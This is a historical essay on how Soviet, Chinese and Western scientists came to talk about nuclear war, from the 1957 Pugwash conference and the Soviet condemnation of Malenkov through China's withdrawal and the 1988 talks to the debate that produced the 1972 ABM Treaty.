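Soviet scientists first attended a meeting of this kind in the West earlier than most accounts of Pugwash suggest. In *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*, a letter of July 1957, the Pugwash hostess mentions that two of her Soviet guests, the chemist Alexander Topchiev and Alexander Kuzin, had attended a conference in London in 1955. Russell had promoted it with a parliamentary association for world government. She had heard that it was small and unrepresentative, with more non-scientists than scientists, and that little had come of it. She traces it to the Russell–Einstein appeal, but its organisers had probably begun work before Russell read his text to the press, since it took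 place only weeks later, just before the August conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy.

The scientists' conference was supposed to meet in New Delhi in December 1956. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had offered hospitality, and the organisers had sent out the invitations. That autumn, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Russell cancelled the meeting because the political situation had become unstable.

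Nothing about fallout had changed in those weeks, and a war between the blocs had, if anything, become easier to imagine. The organisers still gave up their meeting. A shared picture of catastrophe was therefore not enough to bring scientists together at that moment, though this does not refute the claim that such a picture is a precondition, and the delay lasted only about seven months. It is also unclear what would have happened in Delhi, since Rotblat does not say that any Soviet or American scientist had withdrawn.

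By the time the crisis had passed, the Indian offer had lapsed and the organisers needed money. Rotblat remembered a letter that had reached Russell within days of the 1955 press conference. In it, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton praised the manifesto's "dramatic world-wide impact" and offered to pay for a meeting at his seaside house in Pugwash, his birthplace. Some of the organisers had thought the letter was a hoax, because Captain Pugwash was a cartoon pirate known to British children. Rotblat found the village in an atlas, and Eaton confirmed by cable that the offer still stood.

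The manifesto directly prompted Eaton, a rich man, to write, and two years later his money made the conference possible. It is harder to tell how much depended on him. He had already set the house aside for groups of scholars, so he was looking for guests. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had also offered to pay for a conference in Monaco or on his yacht, but Russell wanted nothing to do with Onassis's money.

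### The meeting of July 1957

The 22 participants came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China, France, Poland, Austria, Australia, Canada and Japan. About 70 per cent were physicists, including several who had worked on the Manhattan Project, though the Americans also brought David Cavers, who taught law at Harvard. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, and they regarded it as a single event. Scientists in the West disagreed widely about nuclear policy, and Rotblat and his colleagues expected hostile propaganda to make matters worse once Soviet scientists joined in. Western participants also risked their reputations, because people at the time took anyone who discussed peace with Soviet scientists for a Communist sympathiser or a dupe.

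The first session gave some grounds for the worry. Topchiev spoke in Russian, and his interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, added a lot of party propaganda to the translation. Rabinowitch, who had grown up in St Petersburg, told Pavlichenko that this was not quite what Topchiev had said and translated the speech again. Pavlichenko was more careful after that.

The meeting had three committees, one each on the hazards of atomic energy in peace and war, the control of nuclear weapons, and the social responsibility of scientists. In its report, which the Pugwash Conference (1957) released with its public statement, the first committee estimated the harm from the tests of the previous six years. The main danger came from strontium-90, a radioactive fission product that causes leukaemia and bone cancer. The committee assumed, as some evidence indicated, that the risk is proportional to the dose even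 at very low doses. On that assumption, the tests would raise the incidence of these diseases by about 1 per cent over the next few decades. This meant about 100,000 extra cases over 30 years, on top of some 10 million normal ones, though the committee warned that the true figures might be several times larger or smaller. Nobody would be able to tell which cases the tests had caused. The committee estimated that genetic mutations would seriously injure about the same number of people, spread over many generations.

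These are moderate conclusions. The committee noted that in countries with advanced medicine the average person received considerably more radiation from X-rays than from fallout, and the main statement called the fallout hazard small compared with hazards from natural causes. But the committee added that fallout reached citizens of every country, whether or not they or their governments had approved the tests, so the usual ways of weighing a hazard against its benefits did not apply.

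The participants put the radiological hazards of a general nuclear war at thousands of times those of the tests. They estimated that blast, heat and immediate radiation would kill hundreds of millions of people in the warring countries. If the bombs were dirty, local fallout would kill hundreds of millions more and make large areas uninhabitable for long periods. Countries that no bomb had hit might also suffer genetic and other injury on a large scale. The world then had just under three billion inhabitants. The participants put numbers to the danger the manifesto had described, but they wrote of "an utter catastrophe" and did not repeat its most extreme warning, that the human race might come to an end.

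They also described how such a war might start, which Russell had not done. They thought the greatest peril was a war between two smaller nations in which the United States and the Soviet Union intervened on opposite sides and used atomic weapons on the battlefield. They may well have had Suez in mind. The committee on control thought atomic armaments had gone too far for a completely reliable control system to remain possible, and suggested promptly suspending bomb tests as a good first step.

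### Did the participants bring the picture or make it?

According to the first committee's report, separate calculations in Britain, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had produced results "in good agreement" on the amount of fallout and its effects. This is the best evidence that the participants already shared a picture. The Soviet and Western specialists had evidently been using the same physics and reaching similar totals before they met. If so, the meeting cannot have given them the basic content of the image, and this weakens the product claim.

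The discussion of hazards may have shown the participants that they agreed. Rotblat remembers that Western and Soviet scientists seemed at first to differ about how great the danger was, but soon found the difference to be "a matter of approach rather than of substance". He doesn't explain what the approaches were. The report gives the same estimate in two ways, as a 1 per cent increase and as 100,000 sick people, and perhaps some participants had preferred one and some the other. If they had already known that the other side agreed with them, they would not have needed that conversation, and the organisers would hardly have expected the meeting to collapse. By the end, twenty participants, among them three Soviet scientists, six Americans and one Chinese, had confirmed their agreement to one another by signing a joint statement.

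The evidence for this change is uneven, because the figures and the statement date from the week of the conference, while the fear of a collapse and the apparent split over radiation come from Rotblat's recollections some forty years later. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that people involved in Pugwash or close to it wrote several of its histories, and that many relevant records remain classified.

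Rotblat attributes the meeting's cohesion mostly to the participants' being scientists, who knew one another personally or through their publications and trusted one another's integrity. He does not mention fear. Kraft and Sachse describe the idea that scientists share a common language and can set aside their national loyalties as a myth that the Pugwash leaders found indispensable, and they report constant posturing along national lines at the meetings. Still, even partial trust between scientists can be useful. Topchiev and Rotblat could argue about strontium-90 in terms that both understood, which they could not have done with Marxism. Trust between scientists is a serious rival explanation for the first meeting's success, but it does not explain the timing, since physicists had known and read one another long before 1957.

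Leo Szilard attended but did not sign the conference statement. Rotblat attributes this to Szilard's habit of staying out of public statements. Szilard gave a more specific reason in a letter of August 1957, writing that the text advocated stopping bomb tests in "a somewhat misleading, even though very meek, fashion". He found the statement unexciting but called the meeting "a very important experiment", and he thought the participants would have achieved more if they had spent less time drafting. In a memorandum he proposed private discussions every six months, with observers who could carry ideas to governments. If both powers had sound reasons to keep their bombs, he wrote, the immediate problem was how to live with the bomb and keep the stalemate stable. Szilard feared nuclear war as much as anyone at Pugwash did, but he did not think that describing it again would achieve much.

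The participants at the first Pugwash conference voted unanimously to continue and appointed a committee of Russell, Powell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn. In London that December, Russell argued for large meetings that would address resolutions to the whole world, as the manifesto had done. Szilard, whom the committee had invited, argued for small meetings on immediate political problems, directed at governments. A narrow majority chose small meetings as the main activity, and most of the dialogue that lasted took this form.

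The most direct testimony for the precondition claim is the participants' own account of why they were able to meet, in the Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957). They credited the general belief that nuclear war would bring "universal disaster upon mankind", and the recognition that each side could now inflict any degree of destruction on the other. This is better evidence than a memoir because Soviet and American scientists agreed on the wording at the time. But they presented the belief as one of several things that had created a favourable atmosphere, and did not say that it was necessary for the meeting. They also credited "certain political developments", which they did not name. For the three Soviet signatories, these must have included a decision in Moscow to let them travel.

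## Two governments that rejected the picture: Moscow in 1955 and Beijing to 1960

Three Soviet scientists and one Chinese scientist signed the July 1957 Pugwash conference statement, which described nuclear war as a universal disaster. Two and a half years earlier, the Soviet leadership had condemned its premier for a similar warning. Four months after the conference, by Nikita Khrushchev's account, Mao Zedong told Communist leaders in Moscow that they should not fear atomic bombs. So scientists from both countries could attend while their rulers rejected, or at least refused to endorse, that description of nuclear war. How much this counts against the claim that such dialogues need a shared image of catastrophe depends on what the rulers were rejecting.

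### Malenkov's speech and its condemnation

Premier Georgy Malenkov told voters on 12 March 1954 that a third world war would mean "the destruction of world civilization", in TIME's translation. The American test at Bikini had taken place eleven days earlier, but the *Lucky Dragon* did not reach port with its sick crew until two days after the speech, so the crew's illness cannot have prompted it. Malenkov had Soviet sources, since the managers of the bomb programme reported to him and the Soviet Union had exploded its own thermonuclear device in August 1953. He soon retreated from his warning, and in late April he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that an atomic war would bring down capitalism.

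The party's Central Committee still removed Malenkov as premier on 31 January 1955, and its decree called his March statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Khrushchev, who led the party, read the decree to its members in the Supreme Soviet on 8 February. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) records the reasoning that people who expected the end of civilisation would stop resisting the imperialists who were planning the war, which would help enemies who relied on "atomic blackmail". Khrushchev added that the party had always taught that a war would end capitalism, not civilisation, and would expand Soviet borders. He complained that foreign enemies had seized on Malenkov's phrase and that friends had repeated it.

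The worry about blackmail had some basis. According to the Wilson Center, the Soviet army was still preparing to receive its first atomic weapons when Stalin died in March 1953. The American lead was still very large a year later, and a Soviet premier who said that nobody could survive a nuclear war might have seemed to be signaling that he would give way in a crisis. Khrushchev had a similar fear, and told the Central Committee that if Churchill came to Moscow for a summit, Malenkov might "get frightened and surrender".

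In Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov calls a text by Frédéric Joliot-Curie about the destruction of humankind "goddamn gibberish". Joliot-Curie would sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto a few months later. The Soviet leaders had wondered whether to publish his text, and printed it to spare him embarrassment. Palmiro Togliatti, who led the Italian Communists, had just made what Molotov saw as the same mistake in a speech that a Communist newspaper printed ten days before the meeting. Molotov argued that communists existed to overthrow capitalism. He told the laughing delegates that if communists talked themselves into believing a war would destroy civilisation as well as capitalism, their heads were not on their shoulders but at the opposite end of their bodies.

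Molotov's complaint is good evidence of how far the picture had spread. A French physicist, an Italian party leader and the Soviet premier had all described nuclear war in nearly the same words, and Soviet readers could see Joliot-Curie's version in print.

In the translated records, Malenkov's critics object that his statement contradicted Marxist theory and discouraged the party's supporters. A critic could make both objections while privately believing that he was right about the bombs. Nobody tries to show that he was wrong or estimates how many people or cities would survive.

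The statement was also a small part of the case against him. The decree's other charges included his long alliance with Lavrentiy Beria, whom the leadership had since executed, his support for giving up socialism in East Germany, his promotion of light industry over heavy industry, and his poor management of agriculture. Malenkov protested that his colleagues had seen the March speech before he gave it. Khrushchev repeated this defence to the Central Committee and did not deny it. If the picture of a destroyed civilisation had shocked them, they could have removed it. In his public letter of resignation, Malenkov blamed his inexperience and the state of agriculture, and did not mention nuclear war. He kept his seat in the party's highest body and became minister of power stations.

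### A warning from the bomb-builders

Khrushchev and Molotov had heard much worse from their own scientists. In March 1954 Igor Kurchatov and several colleagues in the Soviet bomb project drafted an article on the danger of atomic war, which they meant to publish as an answer to President Eisenhower's proposal for international cooperation on peaceful atomic energy. The minister in charge of the nuclear programme sent the draft to Malenkov, Khrushchev and Molotov in early April. The leaders did not publish it, and historians could read it only after the Cold War.

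Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote that there was practically no defence against hydrogen bombs and that their mass use would devastate the countries at war. They calculated that within a few years the world's stocks would be large enough for radioactivity to make life impossible over the whole globe, and that exploding about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could have the same effect. They concluded that mankind faced the threat of an end to all life on Earth. Russell's warning of "universal death" the following year was no more extreme and was more carefully hedged.

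The draft reached the leaders after Malenkov's speech, so it did not prompt the speech, though he may have heard the argument earlier from the same people. It matters more as evidence about his accusers, who had seen the calculation ten months before they condemned him for a milder statement. When Molotov said that "no science, no political considerations" could justify Malenkov's words, he may have had the paper in mind, or he may only have wanted emphasis.

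Hardly any record shows what Soviet scientists pictured in the years after Hiroshima, and Kurchatov's paper fills part of that gap. By the spring of 1954, some of the best informed of them had a concrete image of nuclear war that closely resembled the one forming in the West. They worked it out from the physics, without meeting Western colleagues, which is further evidence that dialogue did not produce the image. But Western scientists did not know about the paper. They could read Malenkov's sentence in their newspapers and, a year later, the news of his fall, though his letter of resignation disguised the reasons for it. The two sides had similar images but lacked the mutual knowledge that would have made them a shared one.

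### How the Soviet line moved

At the Twentieth Party Congress in February 1956, Khrushchev dropped the doctrine that war was inevitable as long as imperialism existed. He attributed the change to the growing strength of the socialist countries and of opponents of war everywhere, so he could make it without conceding that Malenkov had been right. He also announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons if the other nuclear powers did the same. In March his diplomats proposed a ban, without inspections, on hydrogen-bomb tests.

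Soviet arms-control policy had begun to change before the congress. In *Moscow and Arms Control*, Clemens (1965) dates the shift to 1954 and 1955, while the leaders were disciplining Malenkov, and describes a growing interest afterward in limited steps such as a test ban. He thinks the military balance between East and West influenced Soviet policy most, followed by Khrushchev's belief that he could coexist, on his own terms, with moderate Western governments. Neither is an image of catastrophe. But a leader who dreads war cares more about the balance that is supposed to prevent it, so fear of war may have had some indirect influence.

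By July 1963 the Soviet party had accepted Malenkov's picture and was using it against Beijing. In a statement that Clemens quotes, the party declared that "the atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle" and that it destroys everybody within range.

The scientists' shared picture may have been enough for the first Pugwash conference, given that their government let them go. But by July 1957 the Soviet party had stopped treating war as inevitable and was proposing a test ban itself, so the scientists at Pugwash were not defying the official line. The London meeting of August 1955, which Topchiev attended, is a stricter test, because it took place six months after Khrushchev's speech to the deputies and before the party changed its doctrine. The Soviet government let Topchiev discuss the subject with Westerners while it officially held that a nuclear war would end in a Communist victory.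 That counts against the claim that a government must accept the picture before its scientists can talk, though one small meeting is weak evidence.

The Soviet scientists are also hard to separate from their government. According to Kraft and Sachse, Topchiev and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn, who both sat on the committee that ran Pugwash, belonged to the Soviet political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. None of those who wrote the secret warning went to Pugwash in 1957, though one of them, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov, attended the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec, the following year.

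### China at Pugwash, 1957 to 1960

In 1955 Russell and Joliot-Curie each wrote to Li Siguang, a prominent Chinese geologist, asking him to support the manifesto. According to a review of Gordon Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, the letters reached the office of Premier Zhou Enlai. Foreign Ministry officials held many meetings about China's position and drafted replies in Li's name. Li took no part in these discussions, and after months of drafting nobody sent Russell an answer. Rotblat attributed the missing signatures to "various reasons". Li's was that officials had decided for him, so his own view of nuclear war would have made no difference.

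Zhou Peiyuan, the theoretical physicist who represented China at Pugwash in 1957, had more freedom and got to know Leo Szilard, among others, but he too had instructions. According to Barrett's *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, senior Communist Party officials helped to choose the Chinese participants, shaped what they said and set their objectives, which included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and demonstrating Chinese solidarity with the Soviet Union. In a chapter of his book, *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), Barrett acknowledges that scientists who met foreigners in person had some say in how they conducted and reported the encounters. Another reviewer of *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* finds that Li and Zhou appear in it mainly as emissaries of the state.

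Zhou's signature on the July 1957 statement is therefore poor evidence of how he pictured nuclear war. It does show that the Chinese authorities were then willing to let their representative endorse a description of nuclear war as a disaster for everyone. The description was also useful to them, since an appeal against nuclear war was aimed mostly at countries with nuclear weapons, and China had none.

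Mao spoke in November at a gathering of Communist leaders in Moscow. The best-known version of his speech is Khrushchev's, which the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes in *China, Russia and the bomb* (Peace and Health Blog, 2022). As Khrushchev remembered the gist, Mao said the Communist side should not fear atomic bombs and missiles because it would win any kind of war. China might lose more than 300 million people, Mao said, but "So what? War is war." He added that the survivors would in time produce more babies than ever.

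Khrushchev was recalling this after years of quarrelling with Mao and had good reason to make him sound monstrous. Clemens warned in 1965 that Moscow and Beijing had both distorted each other's positions, and his example of Soviet distortion was the claim that China was indifferent to a nuclear holocaust. The Chinese text of the speech, which became available later, is less flippant but supports the substance of Khrushchev's account. Mao supposes that a third of the world's people might die, or at worst half, and expects that imperialism would then be gone and the population would recover.

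*The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) provides similar evidence from the Soviet ambassador's reports of a conversation with Mao in July 1958. Mao thought a military conflict with the West was inevitable and predicted a new world war in seven years. He planned to enrol the entire population in a militia and arm it with rifles. But he also recognised the "wisdom" of Soviet efforts to lower international tension, which suggests that he did not simply welcome war.

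Mao did have a picture of nuclear war. The three hundred million deaths he spoke of were nearly half the population of China. Four months earlier, his own representative at Pugwash had signed a statement that also put the immediate dead in the hundreds of millions, yet Mao concluded that his side would win. So rivals can agree on the content of an image, down to the number of dead, while one of them does not regard it as a catastrophe for his own cause. For dialogue, the number of dead may matter less than whether each side thinks it could win.

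Mao's position was also close to what Khrushchev had told the party's deputies in February 1955. Yet Khrushchev says he found Mao's position "deeply disturbing" in November 1957. Either he had changed his mind by then, or he had never quite believed what he said while getting rid of Malenkov.

### The break after Moscow

China took part in Pugwash on and off for three years after Mao's speech. Zhou Peiyuan attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960. According to Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), he again met Jerome Wiesner there, an American engineer who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser. Barrett writes that one Chinese aim in 1960 was a possible back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. China then disengaged from the conferences for the rest of Mao's life.

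The timing of the break does not fit the obvious explanation, Mao's view of nuclear war. If his disbelief in a universal disaster had made dialogue impossible, Zhou should have stopped going after November 1957. Mao seems to have thought much the same in 1960 as he had three years before, so something else must have changed.

Some of the worst quarrels between China and the Soviet Union had little to do with how destructive a nuclear war would be. In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister proposed a jointly built radio station in China for communicating with submarines in the Pacific. Moscow would pay 70 per cent of the cost, which was put at about 110 million roubles. The Chinese wanted the station but insisted on paying for it and owning it. In July the Soviet ambassador proposed a joint fleet, and Mao lost his temper, telling him, "You are no different than Stalin." Khrushchev said afterwards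 that he had been misunderstood, but he later accepted that the proposals had offended a country that foreigners had long dominated.

China also had a grievance over the bomb itself. In a 1963 statement, its government said that Moscow had signed an agreement on new defence technology in October 1957 and had torn it up in June 1959, refusing to supply a sample atomic bomb. Clemens points out that this account comes from one party to a bitter dispute and leaves the terms of the agreement unclear, though Moscow did indicate that it had refused to hand over sample bombs. Soviet technicians left the Chinese nuclear programme in 1960.

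China had sent scientists to Pugwash partly to show solidarity with the Soviet Union. By the end of 1960 little of that solidarity remained, and Pugwash's hosts that year were Soviet. As the rift grew, China also left the World Peace Council, which the Soviet Union dominated. This suggests that Beijing was withdrawing from bodies in which Moscow had influence, whatever they discussed.

The two explanations overlap, because Mao's view of nuclear war may have deepened the split. Wittner writes that Khrushchev, already alarmed by the Moscow speech, decided early in 1958 to postpone sending China the prototype bomb. If so, the speech contributed to the rift, which in turn contributed to China's departure. But the speech did not cause a sudden break. Pantsov and Pivovarov write that military cooperation was still broad in June 1958, when Soviet leaders approved talks on subjects from artillery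 to radiation medicine but forbade their negotiators to show the Chinese working models of atomic weapons. This fits a quiet hesitation over the bomb better than a quarrel over Mao's remarks.

China's weapons programme gave it another reason to stay away. Chinese spokesmen announced in May 1958 that their country planned to produce nuclear weapons, which it could not develop properly without tests. Pugwash participants had recommended from the start that the powers suspend testing. Beijing's position hardened as a test ban became more likely. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground in 1963, Premier Zhou asked Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese bomb project, for a response. In a report called "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu argued that the Americans and Soviets had already carried out nearly all the tests they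 needed and wanted to stop China before its first. Wang writes that Kennedy did hope the treaty would help keep China from becoming a nuclear power.

The split with Moscow best explains why China left when it did. The approach of China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, helps explain why it did not soon return. Both explanations are consistent with Chinese leaders taking nuclear war seriously, since the American and Soviet governments had also tested bombs while warning of the consequences.

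### The talks of 1988

American scientists who visited China in the 1970s tried to interest their hosts in arms control. Some contacts made at Pugwash had survived, and Wiesner renewed his acquaintance with Zhou Peiyuan in 1974. Regular talks began only in 1988, and Wang's account of them is unusually detailed because he had the diary of the American who started the talks.

Wolfgang Panofsky was a particle physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and was advising China on building a particle collider in Beijing. He also chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that had held private arms-control talks with Soviet scientists since the early 1980s. On 23 May 1988, while in Beijing to inspect the collider, he met about 30 Chinese specialists, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Panofsky had called the invitation list "somewhat frightening".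 The only other American in the room was an undergraduate he had recruited to take notes.

The first question after Panofsky's introduction was where his committee's money came from. The Chinese wanted to know how a private group could talk to foreigners about nuclear weapons and still be useful to its government, since nothing of the kind existed in China. Nuclear winter was one of several topics they went on to discuss, along with deep cuts in the superpowers' arsenals, limits on testing, and the danger that Japan or Taiwan might build a bomb. Panofsky said that "eventually our survival depends" on solving such problems, but he did not try to persuade his listeners to accept a particular picture of nuclear war, and they do not seem to have needed one.

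Zhu Guangya, whose approval Panofsky needed, had stayed away from the seminar. The Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, a friend of both men, arranged a lunch for them the next day. Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best. He then obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, the top command of China's armed forces. In October six Chinese specialists met an American delegation for two days in Beijing and reported every evening to Zhu, who told them what to ask next. Both sides agreed to continue. Exchanges lapsed after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. The talks resumed in California in October 1991, and the series lasted for decades.

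Wang traces the Chinese motives mainly to the weapons programme. Under international pressure, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had decided in 1986 to end atmospheric nuclear tests, against the wishes of the people who ran the programme. Zhu and his colleagues learned that diplomacy could suddenly change their work. They expected the United States to propose a ban on all tests soon, and they wanted to know what was coming. Panofsky's help with the collider gave them a reason to trust him and gave the Chinese authorities a reason to oblige him. Wang allows that the Chinese may also have independently wanted to limit nuclear weapons, but in his account no new image of disaster prompted the talks.

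If a shared image means a particular disaster that both sides had described to each other beforehand, this is one of the better counterexamples to the claim that dialogue requires one. It is not conclusive, partly because the relevant Chinese archives are largely closed. People who had designed hydrogen bombs and organised their tests also knew what the weapons could do without hearing it from an American, so both delegations may have taken the catastrophe for granted and moved on to practical matters.

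It is hard to say whether Beijing's picture had changed by 1988. Mao had been dead for twelve years, and nobody at these meetings spoke of winning a nuclear war. One Chinese participant, Du Xiangwan, appealed to the "knowledge and conscience" of scientists to help restrain the arms race. Zhu made the clearest statement, in California in 1991. He spoke of the "enormous destructiveness" of nuclear weapons, but said that people had exaggerated their military importance and that the weapons should serve only to deter others from using them. This differs greatly from Mao's confidence in 1957. But Zhu spoke three years after the talks began, so he may have formed this view during them. He was also discussing the weapons' usefulness rather than what a nuclear war would look like, and his conclusion was close to China's long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

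He continued his work despite this view. When the United States proposed a comprehensive test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded their government to speed up testing again so that China could perfect its newest warheads before a ban came into force. China conducted the last test of that series on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium a few hours later.

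## Missile defence and the ozone layer: how much a vivid picture contributed

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 protocol on the ozone layer both depended on technical arguments that few people would have thought of. Most people expect a shield against nuclear missiles to make a country safer, and nobody can see the gas from a spray can thinning the ozone layer. Governments could learn from a vivid picture of the danger that something terrible might happen, but they still needed someone to explain what would make it more or less likely.

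### How a shield can lead to more missiles

In the early 1960s, both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming warheads. In 1964, American scientists began trying to persuade Soviet colleagues that both countries would be better off without them. They argued that a rival would build more missiles to overwhelm any defence, and that in a crisis each side would have more to gain by firing first.

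Suppose Country B has 200 warheads, and its rival, Country A, could destroy three-quarters of them in a surprise attack. B would have 50 left to fire back, which its leaders think is enough to deter A. Then A builds a defence that can stop 50 warheads. If B launched all 200, 150 would still get through, but if A struck first, the defence could stop everything B had left. B would therefore lose its deterrent, even if A only wanted to protect its own people.

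B now needs 100 warheads to survive a surprise attack if it is to land 50. If A can still destroy three-quarters of B's force, B must own 400.

| Warheads that land on A | B has 200, no defence | B has 200, A has a defence | B has 400, A has a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| B retaliates after a surprise attack | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A has paid for a defence and now faces 350 warheads in a full attack instead of 200, or 400 if the defence doesn't work. Missiles take years to build, so B can't wait to find out whether the defence works and has to plan as if it does. Until B catches up, a crisis is also more dangerous, because A could attack without retaliation and B, knowing this, has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

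The argument depends on interceptors not being much cheaper than warheads. If they were, A could keep adding them faster than B could add missiles, and B would eventually have to give up. American officials thought missiles were cheaper and said so, which later caused them trouble with the Soviet premier.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the same argument with real estimates in a secret discussion of a proposed $10 billion American system. He said that if the Soviet Union did not respond to the system and the United States struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens and only 15 million Americans would die. The Soviet Union would therefore add weapons until it could again kill about 80 million Americans after such an attack. The United States would then have to expand its defences and its missiles, and McNamara expected two decades of escalation.

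### Persuading the Soviet scientists

The Soviet members of Pugwash did not at first accept that peace might depend on each side being able to destroy the other. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe how hard the Americans worked to convince them that limits on missile defence would preserve this mutual threat. The idea was foreign to Soviet military planning too. The armed forces still wanted to be able to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so they had little use for a theory about removing the temptation to do so.

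Much of the persuading took place outside the main conferences. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) traces a smaller US–Soviet study group on arms control to a suggestion at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty was the group's leading American from 1962 until it ended in 1975. The US government did not always welcome such contacts. According to Evangelista and colleagues, in the early 1960s the State Department forbade scientists on the advisory board of the government's arms control agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

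The clearest case of a changed mind is the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, apparently Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws heavily on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, reports that the delegation head was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. Sources differ about his views, and both witnesses were from the side that had been trying to persuade him, but the account is specific enough to take seriously. Lev Artsimovich, the physicist who ran the Soviet fusion programme, also changed his mind.

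Soviet scientists could have found the argument in American journals, and some who never attended Pugwash did turn against missile defence through their own reading and thinking. But the journal articles were about what was good for the United States. At a meeting, an American could explain why a limit would also be good for the Soviet Union, and a Soviet scientist who had known him for several years could judge whether he meant it. This explanation of why the meetings mattered comes from the case study and is plausible, though it can't be tested. The Americans were predicting how each side would respond to the other's defences, not offering a new picture of nuclear war.

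For some years the argument had no effect on public Soviet policy. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American assessment evidently written for NATO's governing council, notes that Soviet officials and scholars had long heard it at Pugwash and elsewhere. They had understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

### Kosygin's objections

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, gave his own rebuttal in London in February 1967. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, and George Brown, his foreign secretary, asked him to consider a mutual halt to missile defences before things went too far. A British diplomat later showed the record of the conversation to an American official, whose notes form the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). The notes are second-hand, but they give an unusually full account of Kosygin's reasoning.

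He thought the British had put the question very oddly. As he understood it, President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara saw no point in building defences because offensive weapons cost less. He called this "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". Brown protested that he wanted to stop the arms race, not to find cheaper systems.

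Kosygin said he fully understood that defences on one side stimulate new offensive weapons on the other. But he argued that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace. He also predicted that any money saved on defence would go into missiles. He said he wanted a programme for giving up all nuclear weapons before the first nuclear war broke out.

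Some of this was surely advocacy. Kosygin acknowledged that the Soviet Union was doing more work on missile defence than the United States, so he had a programme to protect. He also left himself room to change course, saying that such systems were very expensive, that he did not want to develop them and that his government had made no final decision. Still, his moral objection is a natural one, because a person who pictures millions of dead civilians has an obvious reason to want missile defence and may find it repellent to be told that those civilians are safer without it.

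Johnson tried again in June, when he and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Benjamin Read's summary from the following year, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin said that excessive offensive weapons, more than ABMs, were the root of the tension. He said he would discuss defences if the talks also covered offensive weapons. McNamara and Johnson both answered that this was what they had meant. Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by McNamara's speech about cost. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as "bemused" by McNamara's explanation of why defences were destabilising.

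Kosygin also had objections that had nothing to do with missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for their lunch on 25 June, Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin asked how the United States could reduce its military spending while the Vietnam War alone was costing it more than $20 billion. He was prepared to bring experts from Moscow to discuss disarmament, but saw no real prospect of success while that war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled after Israel's defeat of its Arab neighbours about two weeks earlier.

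### From Glassboro to the treaty

The Soviet debate continued at a Pugwash conference in 1967, where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against it. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* reports that this disagreement caught the attention of the political leadership. In December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the smaller study group.

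Moscow agreed to formal arms talks in 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* dates the negotiations from November 1969 to May 1972. The ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, and barred a defence of its whole territory. A companion agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missiles for five years, so offence and defence were limited together, as Kosygin had asked at Glassboro. The two governments reduced the allowance to one defended site each in 1974, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

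By then the argument of 1964 had become official doctrine in Washington. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes a briefing that Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, gave to Congress in June 1972. By limiting defences, he said, the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The Soviet government also adopted this reasoning, in public and in private messages to the Americans. It is less clear whether its leaders believed it, since they may have used American terms to show they were willing to negotiate.

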